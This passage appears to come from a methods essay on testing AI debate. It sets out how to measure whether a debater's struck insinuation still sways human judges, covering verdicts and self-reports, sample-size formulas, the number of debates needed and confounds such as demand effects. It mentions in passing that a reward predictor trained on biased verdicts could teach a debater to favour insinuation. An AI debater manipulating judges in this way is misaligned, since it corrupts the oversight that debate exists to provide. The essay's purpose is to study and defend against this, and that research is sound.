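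If only the debater arguing for the wrong answer makes insinuations, a drop in accuracy could mean either that the struck remark swayed the judges or that the strike distracted them from the evidence. Having the debater arguing for the correct answer insinuate in half of the debates helps separate the two effects. Distraction would lower accuracy whichever side insinuated, while influence would raise it when the correct side did and lower it when the wrong side did.

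Better still, the experimenter can write every debate both ways and show each version to half of its judges, so that an easy question doesn't favour one version. The experimenter should also vary which side speaks first within each debate, since the order may have mattered a lot in the detective debates.

### Verdicts, memory and self-report

The judge should choose a winner first and then give a probability for that answer, which may reveal a belief that the verdict does not. Accuracy is calculated from the verdict. To test memory, the judge should then be asked what was said in the last turn, whether the screener struck anything, and whether either debater quoted the page that the insinuation mentioned. A judge who wrongly answers yes to the last question has mistaken the insinuation for quoted evidence. Judges who saw a marked gap can also be asked what they think was missing.

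The judge's own estimate of the remark's influence should come last, because asking for it earlier would draw attention to the remark.

This estimate cannot replace the comparison of verdicts, because judges must guess what they would have decided without reading the remark, which they cannot observe. If R is 4 percentage points, the remark may have changed as few as four verdicts in a hundred. Nearly all judges could then truthfully report no influence, and a reward predictor trained on their verdicts could still learn to favour insinuation.

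Judges' explanations in the detective debates are hard to use for measuring the influence of a struck remark. One judge called a side "more persuasive" because it had pointed out the colonel's baggy suit with its large pockets. That side had also received the longer argument, and the comment doesn't show whether the length or the suit persuaded the judge. Another judge admitted bias, but meant that they identified with a reserved suspect.

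Self-reports can still help explain a result. If R is large and most judges say they considered the remark useful, a better explanation might reduce R. If most say they tried to ignore it, deleting remarks before anyone reads them looks more promising. Judges who never saw an insinuation should answer a similar question about the last turn, since some will report an influence too.

### How many judges the experiment needs

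For a test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of judges in each of two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are a side's chances of winning in the two groups. The number 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and 0.84 from the 80 percent.

Suppose a side wins 50 percent of the time without the insinuation and 54 percent after it is struck. The bracket is 0.25 + 0.2484 = 0.4984, the squared difference is 0.0016, and n is about 2,450. Five groups of that size require 12,250 judges, who would cost about $55,000 at $4.50 each.

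Comparing struck remarks on opposite sides takes far fewer judges. If A's struck remark raises A's chance to 54 percent and B's lowers it to 46 percent, the difference is 8 points. The bracket is then 0.4968, the squared difference is 0.0064, and n is about 610. Doubling the difference cuts each group to a quarter of its size. The four versions that involve an insinuation or a gap would need 1,220 judges each, or 4,880 in all. Liu and colleagues excluded about 8 percent of their participants, so the laboratory should recruit about 5,300.

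Without a clean control group, the remark's effects on the two sides can't be separated. The 8 points are the sum of those effects, which could be 4 and 4, or 10 and −2. The detective debates showed signs of such an imbalance. Adding a clean control group of another 1,220 judges would reveal a large imbalance but not a small one.

An experiment of this size can detect a residual influence of 4 points but cannot rank the instructions. If a plain instruction left 4 points of influence and one that gave reasons left 2, telling them apart would take about 9,800 judges for each instruction. The estimate of the share of the effect that a strike removes would also be imprecise. If E were 10 points and R were 4, the estimate would be 60 percent, plus or minus about 30 percentage points.

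A non-significant result would not show that R is zero, because with 1,220 judges the margin is 2.8 points. Since training can exploit even a small advantage, a developer may want a margin of one point, which requires about 9,600 judges per version.

### Using the same debates many times

These figures assume that the insinuation works equally well in every debate. But some insinuations will work better than others, and a laboratory would show each debate to many judges. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) argues that researchers should treat their materials as a sample, as they do their participants. Otherwise, they can mistake the quirks of a few debates for a general effect.

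Let k be the number of debates, each shown with the insinuation on either side, and let τ be the standard deviation of R from one debate to another. With n judges in one version of the experiment, the variance of the estimated R is about

0.2484 / n + τ² / k

Adding judges shrinks only the first term. To detect 4 points with 80 percent power, the square root of the whole expression has to be no more than 4/2.8, or 1.43 points. If τ is 5 points, an assumption that a pilot study would have to check, the requirements are:

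| Number of debates | Judges needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 3,150 |
| 40 | 1,760 |
| 100 | 1,390 |
| A different debate for each judge | 1,220 |

The true figures for 20 and 40 debates are slightly higher, because a small sample of debates gives only a rough estimate of τ. Judd and colleagues point out that many researchers expect that enough participants will make up for too few materials. In one field they mention, the average study had 80 participants and only 12 materials.

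Every debate should appear in all five versions. Across the four detective stories, judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 19 points. If debates varied that much and the laboratory used a different set of 20 for each version, accuracy in two versions would typically differ by about 6 points just because the debates were different.

If forty debates all covered a single topic, such as dates in old reports, they might give very similar results. R would then look precise, but the estimate might not hold for debates about computer code or medicine. A laboratory that repeats the experiment should also write new debates, as *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends for experiments of this kind.

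Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, disagrees with the emphasis on the number of items. He argues that five to ten well-chosen items are often enough, and that researchers should check whether each one works for the intended reason. His example is a study with 20 pairs of stories about revealing someone's secret. On average, people were more willing to reveal intentional misdeeds than unintentional ones, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The pair with the largest difference was about a man who cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Participants may have been more willing to reveal the deliberate cutting because they wanted to help him, not punish him.

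For a developer, the average matters more than Simonsohn allows, because training rewards a debater across thousands of debates. But plotting the result for each debate, as he advises, could expose an insinuation that works for the wrong reason, such as one that judges correctly take as a clue. The plot needs cautious reading because, with 20 debates and 3,150 judges, the estimates would typically range from about −3 to 11 points even if R were exactly 4 in every debate.

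### Results that could mislead

A pilot study should first check that the insinuations influence judges. In the four-group trial by Sandberg and colleagues, the prior conviction had barely any influence. If E is 10 points, comparing unstruck insinuations on opposite sides requires only about 95 judges per group.

If the laboratory keeps only the pilot debates in which the insinuation worked, the main experiment will measure R for unusually strong insinuations. Using AI judges to select debates, as Liu and colleagues did, may also favour remarks that work on machines. Selection is reasonable if the aim is to imitate a trained debater, but the laboratory should then say so and collect new verdicts for the main experiment. To estimate R for ordinary insinuations, it should write them by a fixed rule and keep them all.

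Judges who see one crossed-out sentence in a debate can easily guess that the study is about that sentence, and may make a special effort to disregard it or compensate for it. Having each judge read only one debate helps, because people who see several versions can compare them. The laboratory could also strike something harmless, such as a repeated quotation, from every debate, including those without an insinuation. At the end, it can ask judges what they thought the study was about. It should not simply exclude those who guessed correctly, because this would remove more judges from the struck versions and the groups would no longer be comparable.

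If an insinuation carries real information, judges who respond to it sensibly will look as if they failed to disregard it. The experimenter should therefore read the page the remark mentions and confirm that it contains nothing relevant. Assigning insinuations equally to both sides also ensures that, across the experiment, a debater who makes one is no more likely to be right. Judges don't know this, so they may still treat an insinuation as evidence. A separate group could read only the question and the insinuation and say which answer the insinuation favours. If many of them see it as evidence, the experimenter should analyse that debate separately.

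Some participants will misunderstand the task. In the experiments by Sandberg and colleagues, one mock juror had reasonable doubt but voted guilty because the victim was dead. Another voted not guilty of second-degree murder but wrote that they would have convicted on that charge. Before the debate, judges should explain in their own words what they must do with a struck sentence, and only those who understand should continue. If the laboratory excludes people before it assigns the versions, the exclusions cannot make the groups unequal.

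Sandberg and colleagues also acknowledge that a mock trial lasting a few minutes lacks the length, discussion and consequences of a real one. This matters less for AI debate, where the real judges may also be paid workers reading alone at a screen. Experience is a more important difference, because someone who judges debates for months will see hundreds of strikes and may learn to skip crossed-out text or distrust debaters who hint. The laboratory could test this by hiring a smaller group of judges for several weeks, mixing the five versions among their debates and comparing R in the first week with R in the last.
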